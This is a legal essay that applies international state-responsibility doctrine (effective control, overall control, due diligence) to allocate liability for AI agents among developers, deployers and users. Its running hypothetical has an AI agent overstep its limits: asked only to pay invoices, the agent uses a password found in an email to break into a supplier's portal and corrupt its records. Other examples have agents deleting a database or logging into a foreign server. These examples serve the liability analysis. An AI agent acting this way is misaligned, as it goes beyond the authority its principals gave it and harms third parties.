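# Attributing the conduct of AI agents to developers, deployers and users: effective control, overall control and due diligence

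## AI agents, the parties behind them, and how states answer for others' acts

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, without a person approving each step. Unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops, an agent can search the web, send emails, make purchases, or write and run a program, and each step depends on the result of the last. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article about designing states' agents to obey treaties, stresses that the person in charge can direct an agent by giving it only a difficult goal in ordinary language.

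When an AI agent pays the wrong account or breaks into a server, several people and companies have usually contributed, and often none of them chose the harmful action. *Attribution* means treating one party's act as another's in law, and international law has well-developed rules for it. Courts and arbitrators worked them out in disputes over soldiers who ignored orders, rebels paid by foreign governments and state-backed saboteurs. The rules apply to states, and most writers who use them for AI are writing about states. They might also help allocate responsibility among the companies and customers behind an AI agent, but that requires a separate argument.

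### Developer, deployer and user

The developer trains the model. Its choices determine what the model can do and, less precisely, how it tends to behave. The deployer turns the model into a working agent. It connects the tools, grants permissions such as passwords and spending limits, writes instructions that apply to every task, and puts the agent into service. The user, a person or an organisation, gives the agent its task.

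Suppose a software firm sells a bookkeeping agent that runs on another company's model. The firm lets the agent read each client's mailbox and make payments, but instructs it never to pay unknown suppliers. A client asks the agent to settle every overdue invoice by Friday. One supplier's billing portal is locked, so the agent tries a password from an old email, gets in, and corrupts the supplier's records. The client never mentioned passwords. The firm gave the agent access to the mailbox but did not authorize it to use other people's logins. The model's developer trained a model that would try a password it found in an email, but has never heard of the client or the supplier.

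In practice, the roles of developer, deployer and user are often less distinct. A laboratory that sells a coding agent built on its own model is both developer and deployer, and it is also the user when its own engineers use the agent. The deployer's role can also be split. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) makes almost the same three-way distinction, between those who design agents, those who make them available and those who use them, but adds that different actors may design an agent's many parts. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) includes the developers of the software framework around the model among those who might be to blame, if they gave the agent unrestricted shell access, meaning that it could run any command on a computer. It also describes a harder case, in which agents trigger one another's behaviour and responsibility spreads across owners, users and system designers. It leaves open who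 should answer in that case, but asks builders and deployers at least to state what human oversight exists and what it can plausibly achieve.

### Why the agent cannot be the defendant

The supplier in the example cannot sue the agent, because software is not a legal person. A defendant has to be a human being or an entity, such as a company, that has legal rights and duties of its own. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that issues opinions on English law and new technology, published its final statement on unintended harms from AI, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. According to the law firm Freshfields, the statement's reasoning is that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot be liable, so responsibility has to fall on persons who can. The statement defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous", according to *FutureProof*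 (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mills & Reeve. On this account, an AI system can act autonomously under English law but cannot owe damages.

Other legal systems take the same position for now; according to *Treaty-Following AI*, current law universally treats AI systems as objects. Legislatures could change that, and states have already given some degree of legal personality to ships, temples and idols. *Governing AI Agents* notes that some legal scholars have shown interest in holding agents directly accountable. But an agent without assets cannot pay a judgment, so a statute that made it liable would also have to specify who pays, which would again mean finding a person or company behind the agent.

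Sometimes no party can be held responsible for what an AI agent does. The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the argument for this its standard form in 2007, and *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) restates it. If an autonomous agent causes some outcome, responsibility must lie with its developers, its user or the AI itself. It often cannot lie with the developers or the user, because neither has proper control over what the system does. It cannot lie with the AI, because a machine is not the kind of thing that can be held responsible. Nobody is then responsible, and philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

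The argument depends on the premise that a party answers for an act only if it controlled that act. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* rejects the conclusion because developers design and supervise their agents and users have capacities of their own, so each can bear a share of responsibility according to its role. *Governing AI Agents* raises a practical worry about the premise. If liability followed culpability alone, companies could excuse themselves by pointing to the agent's autonomy, and an operator could escape liability by failing to control its own system. Much therefore depends on how much control a party must have, and over what, before somebody else's act counts as its own. International lawyers have argued about this question since the 1980s, in cases about states and armed groups.

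### Attribution and breach

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the rules for states in its *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), usually called the Articles on State Responsibility. The Articles are not a treaty, and their authority comes from their use. *The ILC's State Responsibility Articles*, by Bodansky and Crook, records that the UN General Assembly commended them to governments in December 2001 and left open the question of their future adoption. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) treats the attribution rules in Articles 4 to 11 as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. The paper cites UN surveys that found 163 cases referring to the Articles between 2001 and January 2016, and a further 88 decisions in the survey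 of April 2025.

Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to the state and breaches one of its international obligations. Both conditions are necessary. A customs officer who lawfully searches a lorry performs an act of the state but breaches no obligation. If a burglar robs a foreign embassy, the robbery is not an act of the state, even though the state would be forbidden to do the same thing.

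Lawyers keep the two elements apart by distinguishing two kinds of rule. *Primary* rules set out a state's obligations, such as a treaty clause against attacking hospitals. *Secondary* rules determine when a state has breached an obligation and what follows from the breach. They include the rules on attribution, which determine whether an attack on a hospital counts as the state's act. The Articles contain only secondary rules. Roberto Ago, the Italian jurist who gave the project its structure, insisted on this separation, according to the official commentary in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). Applying the attribution rules to companies is therefore not enough to establish liability. The duty that the company has breached must come from another source, such as a national statute, a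 contract or the general law of negligence.

State responsibility does not generally require damage or an intention to harm; whether either matters depends on the primary rule in question. Attribution is a legal judgment about a relationship, and the International Law Commission warns against treating it as "the mere recognition of a link of factual causality". If a state trains a programmer at a public university and she later robs a bank online, the state has helped to cause the robbery, but the robbery is not the state's act. If the same reasoning applied to companies, training a model would not by itself make each of the model's acts the developer's own.

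The starting point is that private conduct does not count as the state's. Nationality, residence or incorporation in a country does not change this. Four of the Articles supply the exceptions and core cases that matter most for AI agents:

- **Article 4:** the conduct of a state's organs, such as its army, ministries and courts, is the state's conduct.
- **Article 5:** the same holds for a body outside the state apparatus that national law empowers to exercise governmental authority, when it acts in that capacity.
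- **Article 8:** the same holds for persons who in fact act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.
- **Article 11:** the same holds for conduct that the state acknowledges and adopts as its own.

Articles 6, 9 and 10 deal with organs on loan from another state, the collapse of official authority and successful insurrections. Under Article 7, which does not extend Article 8, Articles 4 and 5 still apply when organs and empowered bodies exceed their authority or disobey instructions, so long as they act in their official capacity.

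Most of the controversy is about Article 8. Kubo Mačák, writing on cyber operations, finds three independent standards in it: instructions, direction and control. International courts have also disagreed about how much control a state must have. One line of cases requires control over the particular operation (*effective control*), and another requires a general role in organising, coordinating or planning a group's activity (*overall control*).

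### Answering for one's own omission

A state can also be responsible for harm done by people who have no connection with it. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, about the mines and warned nobody. The Court did not have to settle who had laid them. In the *Tehran* case of 1980, it found Iran responsible because its authorities failed to take appropriate steps when militants seized the United States embassy.

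On this reasoning, the state answers for the inaction of its own police, ministers or coastguard, not for the militants' act. That inaction is attributable to the state under Article 4, like their other acts and omissions, and it breaches a primary rule that required them to act. Such duties usually call for *due diligence*, meaning reasonable steps to prevent harm by others. The International Law Commission notes that cases about omissions are at least as numerous as cases about positive acts.

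Attribution and due diligence claims require different proof and hold the state responsible for different conduct. A claimant who relies on attribution must show a relationship between the state and the attackers, and the state then answers for the attack itself. Due diligence does not require proof of that relationship, but the claimant must show that the state had a duty to prevent the harm and failed to meet it. In the bookkeeping example, an attribution claim would treat the break-in as the software firm's own act. A due diligence claim would be about something the firm itself did or failed to do, perhaps giving an agent a mailbox full of passwords without testing what the agent would do with them.

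### States with agents, and companies with agents

If the client in the example were a tax ministry, and the portal were a server belonging to a foreign government, there would be two disputes. The first would be with the foreign government, over whether the break-in was an act of the ministry's state. The second would be among the ministry, the software firm and the developer, over which of them bears the loss. The Articles on State Responsibility govern the first dispute directly, but could guide the second only by analogy.

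Most existing legal writing is about the literal question of when a state is responsible for an AI system it uses. The answer looks fairly easy for armed forces. Zigane (2026), in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, reasons that an army is an organ of the state, so hostilities it conducts with AI are attributable to the state under Article 4; attribution is harder for armed groups outside the state, where someone must prove control.

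Writers disagree about what the law attributes to a state. The International Law Commission wrote in 2001 that every act of a state must involve "some action or omission" by people, which seems to exclude conduct by software. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that "some" human involvement is a low bar, since people deploy, configure and prompt the agents, and that an agent's conduct could count as the state's without the agent having legal personality. A reply on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2024) doubts that states can name autonomous AI systems as their organs, and would trace responsibility through the human acts of deploying and using them. Bérénice Boutin, who wrote the general study *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, also attributes the conduct through the commander's decision to deploy, though the reply criticises her for relying on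 causality.

These views may well lead to the same result for an ordinary military strike, but they could lead to different results when an agent does something that nobody decided on. If the agent's own conduct is the state's conduct, the break-in at the foreign server is an act of the state, and only the question of breach remains. If only the human decision to deploy counts, a tribunal has to ask whether that decision breached an obligation, and a ministry that ordered invoice processing has a better defence.

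The same tests could perhaps be applied by analogy to divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users. No tribunal could hold a software firm liable under Article 8 itself, because the International Law Commission confined the Articles to states. International law also does not bind companies directly, as the Partnership on AI's *AI Agents & Global Governance* observes, and *Treaty-Following AI* largely excludes agents in private hands from its scope. Applying the tests to companies is therefore a proposal for national law or for contracts between the parties, and it has to offer something that existing private law doctrines do not.

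Discussions of AI agents often combine the question of state responsibility with that of company liability. *Treaty-Following AI* gives three reasons for the responsibility gap in international law: the law does not yet automatically attribute public agents' acts to states, state responsibility rarely arises for unforeseeable harm, and private businesses have no international liability. The first two reasons concern states, while the third concerns companies and would remain even if every doubt about states were removed. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* likewise notes that companies' human rights commitments are voluntary, then states without qualification that agents' actions are not directly attributable to a state. That is a fair default for an agent that a private firm runs for its own customers, but it goes too far for one that an army operates.

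### What makes the analogy attractive

A government that backs a militia abroad and a company that deploys an AI agent each equip a capable actor, direct part of what it does and leave the rest to it. When something goes wrong, each can say that it never ordered what happened. *Treaty-Following AI* points out that a deploying state supplies the computing power its agents need to run at all, which makes them more dependent on the state than most militias are on their sponsors. *Acting with AI* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "arrange a speaking slot" and does not choose whom it contacts or what terms it offers. That user has directed about as much as a sponsor who names a target and leaves the method to the fighters.

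Another advantage of the tests for AI is that they examine the relationship between the actor and the party behind it, so a court need not decide whether the agent intended anything or understood what it was doing. The court also need not attribute the conduct to only one party, since the International Law Commission accepts that the same conduct may be attributable to several states at once.

But the analogy is weaker because a militia is made of people. The Commission separates private conduct from the state's in order to limit responsibility to what engages the state as an organisation, and to recognise the autonomy of persons who act on their own account. The second reason does not obviously apply to software, which does not act on its own account. Militia members can also stand trial, so they remain answerable, at least in principle, even if a claimant fails to prove that a foreign government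 controlled them. If a claimant fails to connect an AI agent's act to the developer, the deployer or the user, no one is answerable for it, so a strict test of control leaves the victim worse off than in the cases for which judges designed it.

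## Effective control: answering only for acts one directed

Under the strictest attribution test, a party is responsible for somebody else's act only if it ordered that act or ran the operation in which the act took place. Paying, training and arming the person who did it is not enough. The International Court of Justice adopted this test in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, and applied it again in 2007 to the massacre at Srebrenica.

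### The contras and the attacks on the ports

The Sandinistas overthrew Nicaragua's Somoza dictatorship in 1979. Former members of the dictatorship's National Guard and civilian opponents of the new government then took up arms against it, at first with little money or organisation. The United States financed these rebels, the contras, from 1981. Congress allowed up to $24 million for them in the 1984 fiscal year, but after September 1984 it funded only "humanitarian assistance" such as food, clothing and medicine. The United States also provided training, weapons, aircraft to drop supplies, radar coverage and intelligence on Sandinista troop movements. Edgar Chamorro, a former contra leader, swore that the CIA had chosen or approved all the leaders of his organisation. He said that in 1983 the CIA told the fighters not to destroy farms and crops, but in 1984 it told them to do so.

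Nicaragua accused the contras of kidnapping, torture, rape and the killing of prisoners and civilians. It argued that the contras were mercenaries with no real autonomy and that their abuses were therefore acts of the United States.

The Court found that the United States had "largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organized" the main contra force, and that American advisers had at least collaborated closely in planning some operations. But it held that even a decisive share in the financing, training, choice of targets and planning was not enough to attribute the contras' abuses to the United States, because the contras could well have committed them without American control. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control of the military or paramilitary operations" during which the abuses happened.

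One of Nicaragua's arguments shows how specific the proof had to be. Nicaragua argued that the United States had decided when each contra offensive would begin, because new American money had arrived before every one. The Court agreed that the contras might have been unable to attack until the money came, but held that this did not prove that the United States had provided each payment to launch a particular offensive, or had planned that offensive.

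The Court did hold the United States responsible for attacks by another group, Latin American operatives who were paid by the CIA and were not contras. In 1983 and 1984, they attacked Nicaraguan ports, oil installations and a naval base, and mines exploded in the harbours. American personnel planned and supported the raids and gave the operatives direct instructions. The Court had no proof that American soldiers took a direct part, but it treated the attacks and the mining as the United States' own uses of force.

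The United States also answered for its own support of the contras, because arming, training and financing them broke the rule against intervening in another state's affairs. In 1983 the CIA had produced a manual on psychological warfare for the contras, and the Court found that it encouraged violations of humanitarian law. But the Court found no basis for treating any violations that followed as acts of the United States.

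### Srebrenica

In July 1995 the Bosnian Serb army captured Srebrenica, in eastern Bosnia, and killed thousands of Muslim men. Bosnia had already sued neighbouring Yugoslavia, which Serbia later replaced in the case. The Yugoslav government had given the Bosnian Serbs substantial financial support and paid the salaries of some of their army's officers.

The Court found in 2007 that the killings were genocide. But members of the Bosnian Serb army's command had decided on them, and Bosnia had not shown that Belgrade gave the instructions or had effective control. By thirteen votes to two, the Court held that Serbia had not committed genocide, though it also found that Serbia had failed in its separate duty to prevent genocide.

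Bosnia argued that because genocide consists of many acts spread over time and territory, the Court should ask whether Serbia controlled the campaign as a whole. The Court refused, because the attribution rules stay the same however grave the wrong, unless states have clearly agreed on a special rule. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) reprint the passage in which the Court required instructions or effective control "in respect of each operation in which the alleged violations occurred". The Court also declined to adopt the looser test of overall control, which a criminal tribunal had proposed in 1999.

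### Instructions, direction and control

Article 8, with its three grounds of instructions, direction and control, became more permissive during drafting. Mačák's *Decoding Article 8 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility* traces the text through three versions. Roberto Ago's 1974 draft covered only people acting "on behalf of" the state. In 1998 James Crawford, by then the Commission's special rapporteur on the subject, proposed "on the instructions of, or under the direction and control of". The drafting committee changed "direction and control" to "direction or control" so that a claimant would not have to prove both. Many lawyers, including Crawford, still treat direction and control as one standard, but the Commission states in its official commentary that any one of the three grounds is sufficient, provided that it relates to the conduct that broke the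 law.

*Instructions* are the simplest case. A state tells a private person to do something, and the person agrees and does it. Mačák's example is a government that tells a university's IT department to flood a particular target with traffic until it fails. The instruction can leave out details, but it must show that the state wanted the unlawful act done. In 1979 Ayatollah Khomeini urged young Iranians to expand their attacks on the United States and Israel. The International Court of Justice held that this general appeal did not authorize seizing the American embassy. Sharing hackers' aims or cheering them on does not count as instructing them either.

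Courts have given *direction* much less attention. Mačák understands it as a continuing relationship in which the state guides a subordinate without specifying each act. Threats or inducements are usually evidence of such a relationship, according to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body in a 2005 subsidies dispute. Mačák applies the idea to Stuxnet, the malicious program that reportedly destroyed about a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Reports suggested that separate teams wrote parts of the program, and that some worked under contract, probably without knowing what the whole was for. If a state managed those teams over a long project, it directed them, even if it never told any of them to damage a centrifuge. Chen and colleagues use the same example but caution that nobody has proved who was behind the operation.

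*Control* must extend to the operation itself. Mačák describes a state that takes part in the planning, picks the targets and gives operational support throughout, so that it governs how the operation begins, proceeds and ends. The state need not control every wrongful act within the operation. Even so, few claimants are likely to succeed. In both of the leading cases, about the contras and Srebrenica, the Court found that control was missing. In an example from Chen and colleagues that would qualify, a state secretly hires a software company to hide malicious code in a popular program, oversees the production, and makes sure that the company distributes the program to the intended victims. Giving hackers money, tools or shelter would not qualify. Chen and colleagues report that effective control remains the majority view, and cite the Netherlands, Brazil, Norway and Ireland among the states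 that have taken positions on it for cyber operations.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding study by international experts of how international law applies in cyberspace, offers a more concrete list of three indicators of effective control for cyber operations. As *Treaty-Following AI* quotes the Manual, a state has effective control where it "determines the execution and course of the specific operation", where it can cause the operation's constituent activities to occur, or where it can order activities already under way to stop. If any one indicator is enough, a state could have effective control of an operation merely because it was able to stop it. Chen and colleagues, who also cite the Manual, describe a cumulative standard under which the state must both control the operation from start to finish and retain the power to frustrate it. This cumulative reading fits the contra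 case much better, since the Court there asked what the United States had actually done with its influence.

### Why the bar is so high

The Court reasoned in 2007 that a state is responsible only for its own conduct, including the conduct of people who act on its behalf. Mačák connects this with an assumption about persons in general: the law should attribute to someone only the acts that he or she willed. Most people accept something like this in ordinary life. A government that sends rifles to rebels should answer for that choice under whatever rule forbids it, but it has not chosen to have a prisoner shot. If a court treats the shooting as the government's act anyway, it blurs the difference between arming a brutal militia and ordering an execution.

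A practical argument for a strict test is that it slows retaliation. Mačák points out that a looser test would make it easier to accuse a rival state of an attack it had nothing to do with. States may retaliate based on such accusations, particularly after cyberattacks, when evidence is poor and governments are quick to anger.

Similar reasons apply to companies, although neither the Court nor Mačák was writing about them. A model developer may have millions of users. If supplying the model were enough for attribution, every fraud committed with an agent built on it would count as the developer's own. The developer could not predict which acts it would answer for, and could do little to limit them except withdraw the model. Under the effective control test, a company can avoid attribution by keeping its own orders lawful and running its own operations properly.

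A sponsor who wants deniability can avoid attribution under the effective control test by not giving precise orders. Some of the writers Mačák discusses object that this makes it too easy for governments to hide their cyber operations. A software firm might likewise write few instructions and monitor nothing, and would then have less control over its agent than a careful competitor. Defenders of the test can answer that the careless firm is still liable for its carelessness, just as the United States was still liable for arming the contras. I think this is a good answer only where the law imposes a duty of care that covers the harm. In the contra case, the rule against intervention already existed and the United States had plainly broken it.

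### Prompts, permissions and approvals

Article 8 applies to developers, deployers and users only by analogy. *Treaty-Following AI* considers attribution fairly easy when a state deploys the agent, because the state writes the prompts and the agent therefore acts on its instructions. This reasoning is convincing for whatever the prompt asks for, but less so for steps the agent chose itself, and harmful acts will often be such steps.

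In the bookkeeping example, the client's *task prompt* to settle every overdue invoice is an instruction, and the client ordered the payments the agent made. The instruction does not cover the break-in at the supplier's portal, because it shows only a wish to have bills paid. Mačák warns that a deliberately vague state risks having its words interpreted broadly, but he also requires that the words show a will to authorize the unlawful conduct. "Get into that portal, I don't care how" would meet that requirement, even though it mentions no password.

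A government that gives a militia a vague order may be trying to avoid responsibility, but users give AI agents vague orders because agents are useful when nobody has to write out the steps. A court that treated every open-ended prompt as permission for whatever followed would be abandoning the effective control test. It would do better to ask whether an ordinary reader of the prompt, knowing what the user knew, would have understood it to request the harmful step.

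The deployer's *standing instructions* look more like direction because they apply to every task and guide the agent over a long period. With human proxies, much of the argument would be about whether the group was subordinate to the state at all, and evidence of threats or payments would matter. No such evidence is needed for software that a firm has configured. But the direction must still relate to the wrongful conduct. The bookkeeping firm's instruction never to pay unknown suppliers has no bearing on logins. If the firm had written "if a portal is locked, look for credentials in the mailbox", it would have directed this break-in and any others like it, even without knowing about them in advance.

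*Permissions* are closer to equipment. The firm gave the agent access to the mailbox, and without that access the agent would never have found the password. Similarly, the contras could not have mounted some of their operations without American supply aircraft, but the Court did not treat the supply as direction. Access can be evidence of an instruction when it has only one plausible use. If a firm gives an agent a stolen password for a competitor's server and tells it to "do some market research", the password is evidence of what the firm meant. Access to a mailbox full of ordinary business correspondence is not evidence of such an instruction, because it has many plausible uses.

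*Live approval* is the clearest case for attribution. Before certain steps, such as sending a payment, some agents wait for approval from a person, who decides whether that specific step happens. If the client had been shown "log in with the password from this email?" and clicked yes, the login would be the client's act on any reading of Article 8. This should hold even if the client clicked without reading, because someone who signs an order unread has still given it. But approving a request to "open the supplier's portal" does not authorize a break-in, because that wording leaves out the fact that would have made the client hesitate.

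It also matters how a court defines the operation. Effective control extends to an operation and not only to single acts, so a user who does control an operation may answer for a wrongful step in it that he or she never approved. Consider a programmer who works alongside a coding agent all afternoon, corrects its plan, chooses its next target and reads its results. If the agent deletes a stranger's database in the course of that work, the programmer was running the operation in much the way the Court required. The bookkeeping client typed one sentence and went home. The break-in was certainly part of the invoice job, but the client controlled only how the job began. (Whether attribution survives when an agent disobeys an express order is a further difficulty.)

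The *developer* is the furthest from effective control. Its training of the model may well explain why the agent tried the password, but that is not enough for effective control. The United States trained the contras and gave them a manual that encouraged abuses, yet those abuses did not count as its own acts. A developer would have to do something more specific, such as training a model to break into a named company's systems and then releasing it for that purpose.

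So under this test the break-in is the agent's act alone. The supplier would have to find a fault in what the firm, the client or the developer did, perhaps in giving the agent an unfiltered mailbox.

### The power to switch an agent off

*Treaty-Following AI* argues that effective control reaches much further than this, at least for states. A state that deploys an agent provides the infrastructure, including the internet connection and software tools, for everything the agent does, so it is involved in causing the parts of the operation to occur. It can also usually pause or halt the agent at a moment's notice. The article concludes that the Tallinn indicators "naturally apply", even to agents with considerable autonomy. It also argues that dependence on computing power could make an agent a de facto organ of the state, but that argument concerns the separate test of complete dependence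 under Article 4.

The article acknowledges a tension in its position. One reason for wanting treaty-following agents is the fear that other agents will behave lawlessly, and it seems odd to say that a state effectively controls a lawless agent. The article's reply is that states control people and software by different means. A militia complies because it may later lose money or political support if it doesn't, and states do not usually fit fighters with devices that could stop them mid-act. An AI agent depends at every moment on the state's computers, and the state can build in limits and a kill switch that work while the agent is running. According to the article, both relationships are legally valid forms of effective control.

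The main objection is that having the power to stop an operation is different from directing it. The Court drew this distinction in 1986. A congressional committee had reported that the contras were an independent force that the United States could control only by ending its aid. The Court thought this showed how much *potential* for control the contras' dependence created. But whether the United States had directed their campaign depended on how far it had used that potential, and the evidence did not settle this. The Court took this view even though it found that, for at least one period, the contras could not have carried out their most significant operations without American support.

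This finding weakens the article's comparison with militias. The article explains a state's effective control over human proxies by its ability to deter them, for instance with the prospect of losing support. The United States could deter the contras in this way, but the Court did not regard that ability as effective control. If the explanation fails for human proxies, the comparison cannot support the article's argument about AI.

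The law on state-owned companies is similar. A state that owns a company can usually replace its directors and often close it, but the International Law Commission's commentary, reprinted in the United Nations volume, does not attribute the company's conduct to the state merely because the state founded or owns it. The Commission cites the decisions of a tribunal that heard American claims against Iran after the 1979 revolution. The tribunal did not attribute a state-owned oil company's seizure of property to Iran when nobody proved that Iran had used its ownership to bring about the seizure. It did attribute conduct to Iran in cases where the state had used its ownership or control specifically to achieve a particular result.

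Private parties raise a further problem, because several of them can halt the same agent. The developer can revoke access to its model, the company that rents out the servers can disconnect them, the deployer can disable the agent, and the user can cancel the task. If the ability to halt an agent amounts to effective control, all four controlled the break-in at the supplier's portal, even though the server company knew nothing about the agent's bookkeeping work. The test would then no longer identify which party directed the break-in.

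The best reply to all this is that an agent can be stopped at once. When the United States ended its military aid in October 1984, the contras went on fighting, and the Court mentioned this when it declined to find that they were completely dependent. An agent stops when it loses its computing power, so the contra case does not strictly decide what follows from a power that is total and immediate. Choosing not to use such a power can also be a way of exercising control. Suppose an official at a ministry is watching the ministry's agent on a screen, sees it enter a password that belongs to a foreign government, and lets it continue. She knew what the next step was and could have prevented it with one click. It seems fair to say that she decided it should happen, and that the ministry exercised control over the rest of the intrusion.

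But the reply works only if someone is watching. A login takes a second or two, and people use agents largely so that they can attend to something else. If the same agent enters the same password at three in the morning, with no one at the screen, nobody has decided anything about that password. One can still fault the ministry for not having someone on duty or an automatic alarm, but that omission is a matter of due diligence, and having a kill switch does not amount to ordering the login.

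*Treaty-Following AI* also mentions guardrails, another kind of run-time control, which I think support its case better. A deployer that limits an agent to three actions, on a fixed list of suppliers, has decided most of the course of the operation before it begins. If the agent causes harm through one of those actions, the deployer's claim that it lacked control is weak. At the other extreme, a deployer that gives an open-ended agent a browser and a mailbox has left the choice of method to the software. The kill switch may work equally well in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference in control.

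States could avoid arguing over effective control by agreeing on a rule in advance. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests a treaty clause under which the actions of any AI system deployed under a state's jurisdiction or control count as that state's actions. Between the parties to such a treaty, nobody would have to prove effective control of a particular operation. A software firm and its client could agree on something similar in their contract, but that would mainly settle which of them bears the loss. The supplier whose records the agent corrupted did not sign the contract and would generally still need another basis for a claim.

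## Overall control: answering for an organised group one equips and helps to run

Under the looser test of *overall control*, a sponsor is responsible for what an organised group does if the sponsor both supports the group and helps to run it. The claimant does not need to find an order or show who controlled the operation in which the harm occurred. The ICTY (1999), the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, formulated this test in its appeal judgment against Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, openly disagreeing with the International Court of Justice's treatment of the contras.

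### The question in the Tadić case

Prosecutors had charged Tadić with grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, which the tribunal could punish only if they happened in an international armed conflict. The war in Bosnia was clearly international until 19 May 1992, because the Yugoslav army was fighting there. On that day the army formally withdrew, and a Bosnian Serb army carried on the war against the Bosnian government. The conflict now looked like a civil war, unless the Bosnian Serb army was acting on behalf of Yugoslavia. The trial judges applied the effective control test, found that Yugoslavia lacked that control, and acquitted Tadić of the grave breaches.

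On appeal, the prosecution argued that the law of state responsibility was irrelevant and that a "demonstrable link" between the two armies was enough. The defence conceded that the facts would meet that test, but the appeal judges did not decide the question on that basis. Humanitarian law, the body of rules for conduct in war, protects irregular fighters who "belong" to a state at war, and the judges inferred that the state must have some control over them. They found no rule in humanitarian law on how much control is required, so they turned to the general law on when a private person acts for a state. They held that the same criteria must apply whether a court is classifying a war or deciding if a state is responsible.

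The judges found the test in the contra judgment unpersuasive. They reasoned that attribution rules exist to prevent a state from giving private people tasks its officials should not perform and then disowning those people. They saw no reason why this purpose should require a high degree of control in every case.

They also argued that other courts had not required effective control. A claims commission had attributed a killing by an irregular auxiliary of the Mexican army to Mexico without asking who ordered it. The tribunal that heard American claims against Iran had held Iran responsible for revolutionary guards who forced Americans from their home, kept them in a hotel for three days and took their money at the airport. The European Court of Human Rights had held Turkey responsible when the authorities in northern Cyprus kept a woman from her property. A German court had found that the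 Bosnian Serbs were fighting on Belgrade's behalf.

These cases show that courts do not always require specific instructions, but they are weaker support for a new rule about foreign militias. The Mexican auxiliary belonged to Mexico's own forces, and the Iranian guards were doing police and customs work inside Iran. The Cyprus case depended on the large number of Turkish troops on the island, so it was about control of territory at least as much as control of a group. The German court was deciding whether a war was international, not whether Yugoslavia owed reparation.

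### What a claimant has to prove

Under the tribunal's formula, a state has overall control of a military group when it has a role in "organising, coordinating or planning the military actions" of the group, in addition to financing, training, equipping or supporting it. The state need not choose the targets, plan every operation or give orders about any particular act. A state with overall control answers for what the group's members do, even when they act against its instructions.

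Support alone, however generous, does not establish overall control. Several states gave bases, money and military aid to movements such as the PLO and the ANC, but even the governments fighting those movements did not attribute the movements' acts to the supporting states. The judges also wanted stronger evidence of control where the group operates outside the sponsoring state's territory, but they thought control might be easier to establish where a neighbouring state is trying to enlarge its territory through the group.

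The lower threshold applies only to groups with a hierarchy. An organised group has a chain of command, a set of rules and outward symbols of authority, and its members normally conform to the group's standards and obey its head. A state that helps to run such a group can therefore influence what the members do without instructing them directly.

For a lone individual or an unorganised crowd, the tribunal kept a strict standard, under which the state must have given specific instructions to commit the act or have publicly approved it afterwards. In the tribunal's reading of the *Tehran* embassy case, the students who stormed the building were not an organised armed group and had no instructions from Iran, so the attack was not Iran's act. Iran became responsible for the continuing occupation once its leaders endorsed it.

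The judges recognised a further standard for people whose behaviour within a state's structure makes them its organs in fact. It required no proof of instructions. The judges cited prisoners at the Belsen concentration camp whom the Germans had placed in authority over other prisoners, and a Dutch civilian who took part in killings in Poland while wearing a German uniform.

The appeal judges readily found that Belgrade had overall control of the Bosnian Serb army. That army had the same ranks and structure as the Yugoslav army, kept many of its officers, and pursued the same objectives. Belgrade paid the officers' salaries and helped to direct operations. The trial judges had looked for orders from Belgrade that overrode the local commanders, but the appeal judges thought such orders would rarely have been necessary between forces "of the same mind". They also criticised the trial judges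 for taking at face value arrangements that Belgrade had made to hide its role. The appeal judges found Tadić guilty on nine additional counts.

### The International Court's rejection and Cassese's defence

In 2007 the International Court of Justice considered the conduct of the same Bosnian Serb army at Srebrenica and declined to apply the overall control test. *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment* (Cassese, 2007) sets out the Court's reasons and attacks them. Antonio Cassese was defending his own work, since he had sat on the Tadić appeal bench (ICTY press release, *Tadic Case*, 1999).

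The Court first said that a criminal tribunal did not need to settle general questions of state responsibility to try individuals, so the tribunal's views on them carried less weight. It accepted that overall control might be suitable for deciding whether a war is international, but rejected it as a test for attribution. It reasoned that two such different questions need not have the same standard, and that overall control would make states responsible without the instructions, direction or control that Article 8 requires.

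The distinction between the two questions is sensible. Classifying a war as international too readily mainly gives prisoners and civilians the fuller protection of the law for wars between states, whereas attributing conduct too readily holds a government responsible for killings it did not order. Mohamed Shahabuddeen, who presided over the Tadić appeal, had made a similar distinction in a separate opinion. He thought the judges had to decide only whether Yugoslavia was using force through the Bosnian Serb army, which takes less proof than showing that Yugoslavia was responsible for the army's crimes.

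Cassese replies that the Court never showed that the two standards differ in practice. His strongest criticism is that the Court's argument is circular. The Court announced effective control in 1986 without citing any state practice, the International Law Commission adopted the idea based on that judgment, and the Court then cited the Commission's text as customary law. He also argues that the Court could not reject overall control just by saying that it widens responsibility, because the Court still had to prove that the wider rule was not the law.

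Cassese also explains why the standard of attribution should differ for individuals and groups. A private person who has injured a foreign state could try to blame a government by claiming to have worked for it, so a court should require proof that the government gave instructions. A state that funds a hierarchical group and takes part in its planning will normally have a say in all its activities, and cannot plausibly claim to have had nothing to do with its crimes.

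His best supporting evidence comes from a United Nations working group, which in 2000 examined detention at Al-Khiam, a prison in southern Lebanon run by a local militia, the South Lebanon Army. Israel financed the militia, sometimes trained it, received information from interrogations and coordinated military activity with it, although Israeli officials said the militia also used its own judgment. The working group concluded that the militia was acting on Israel's behalf. Unlike most of the older cases, this one concerned a foreign state and a militia abroad, but the working group was not a court.

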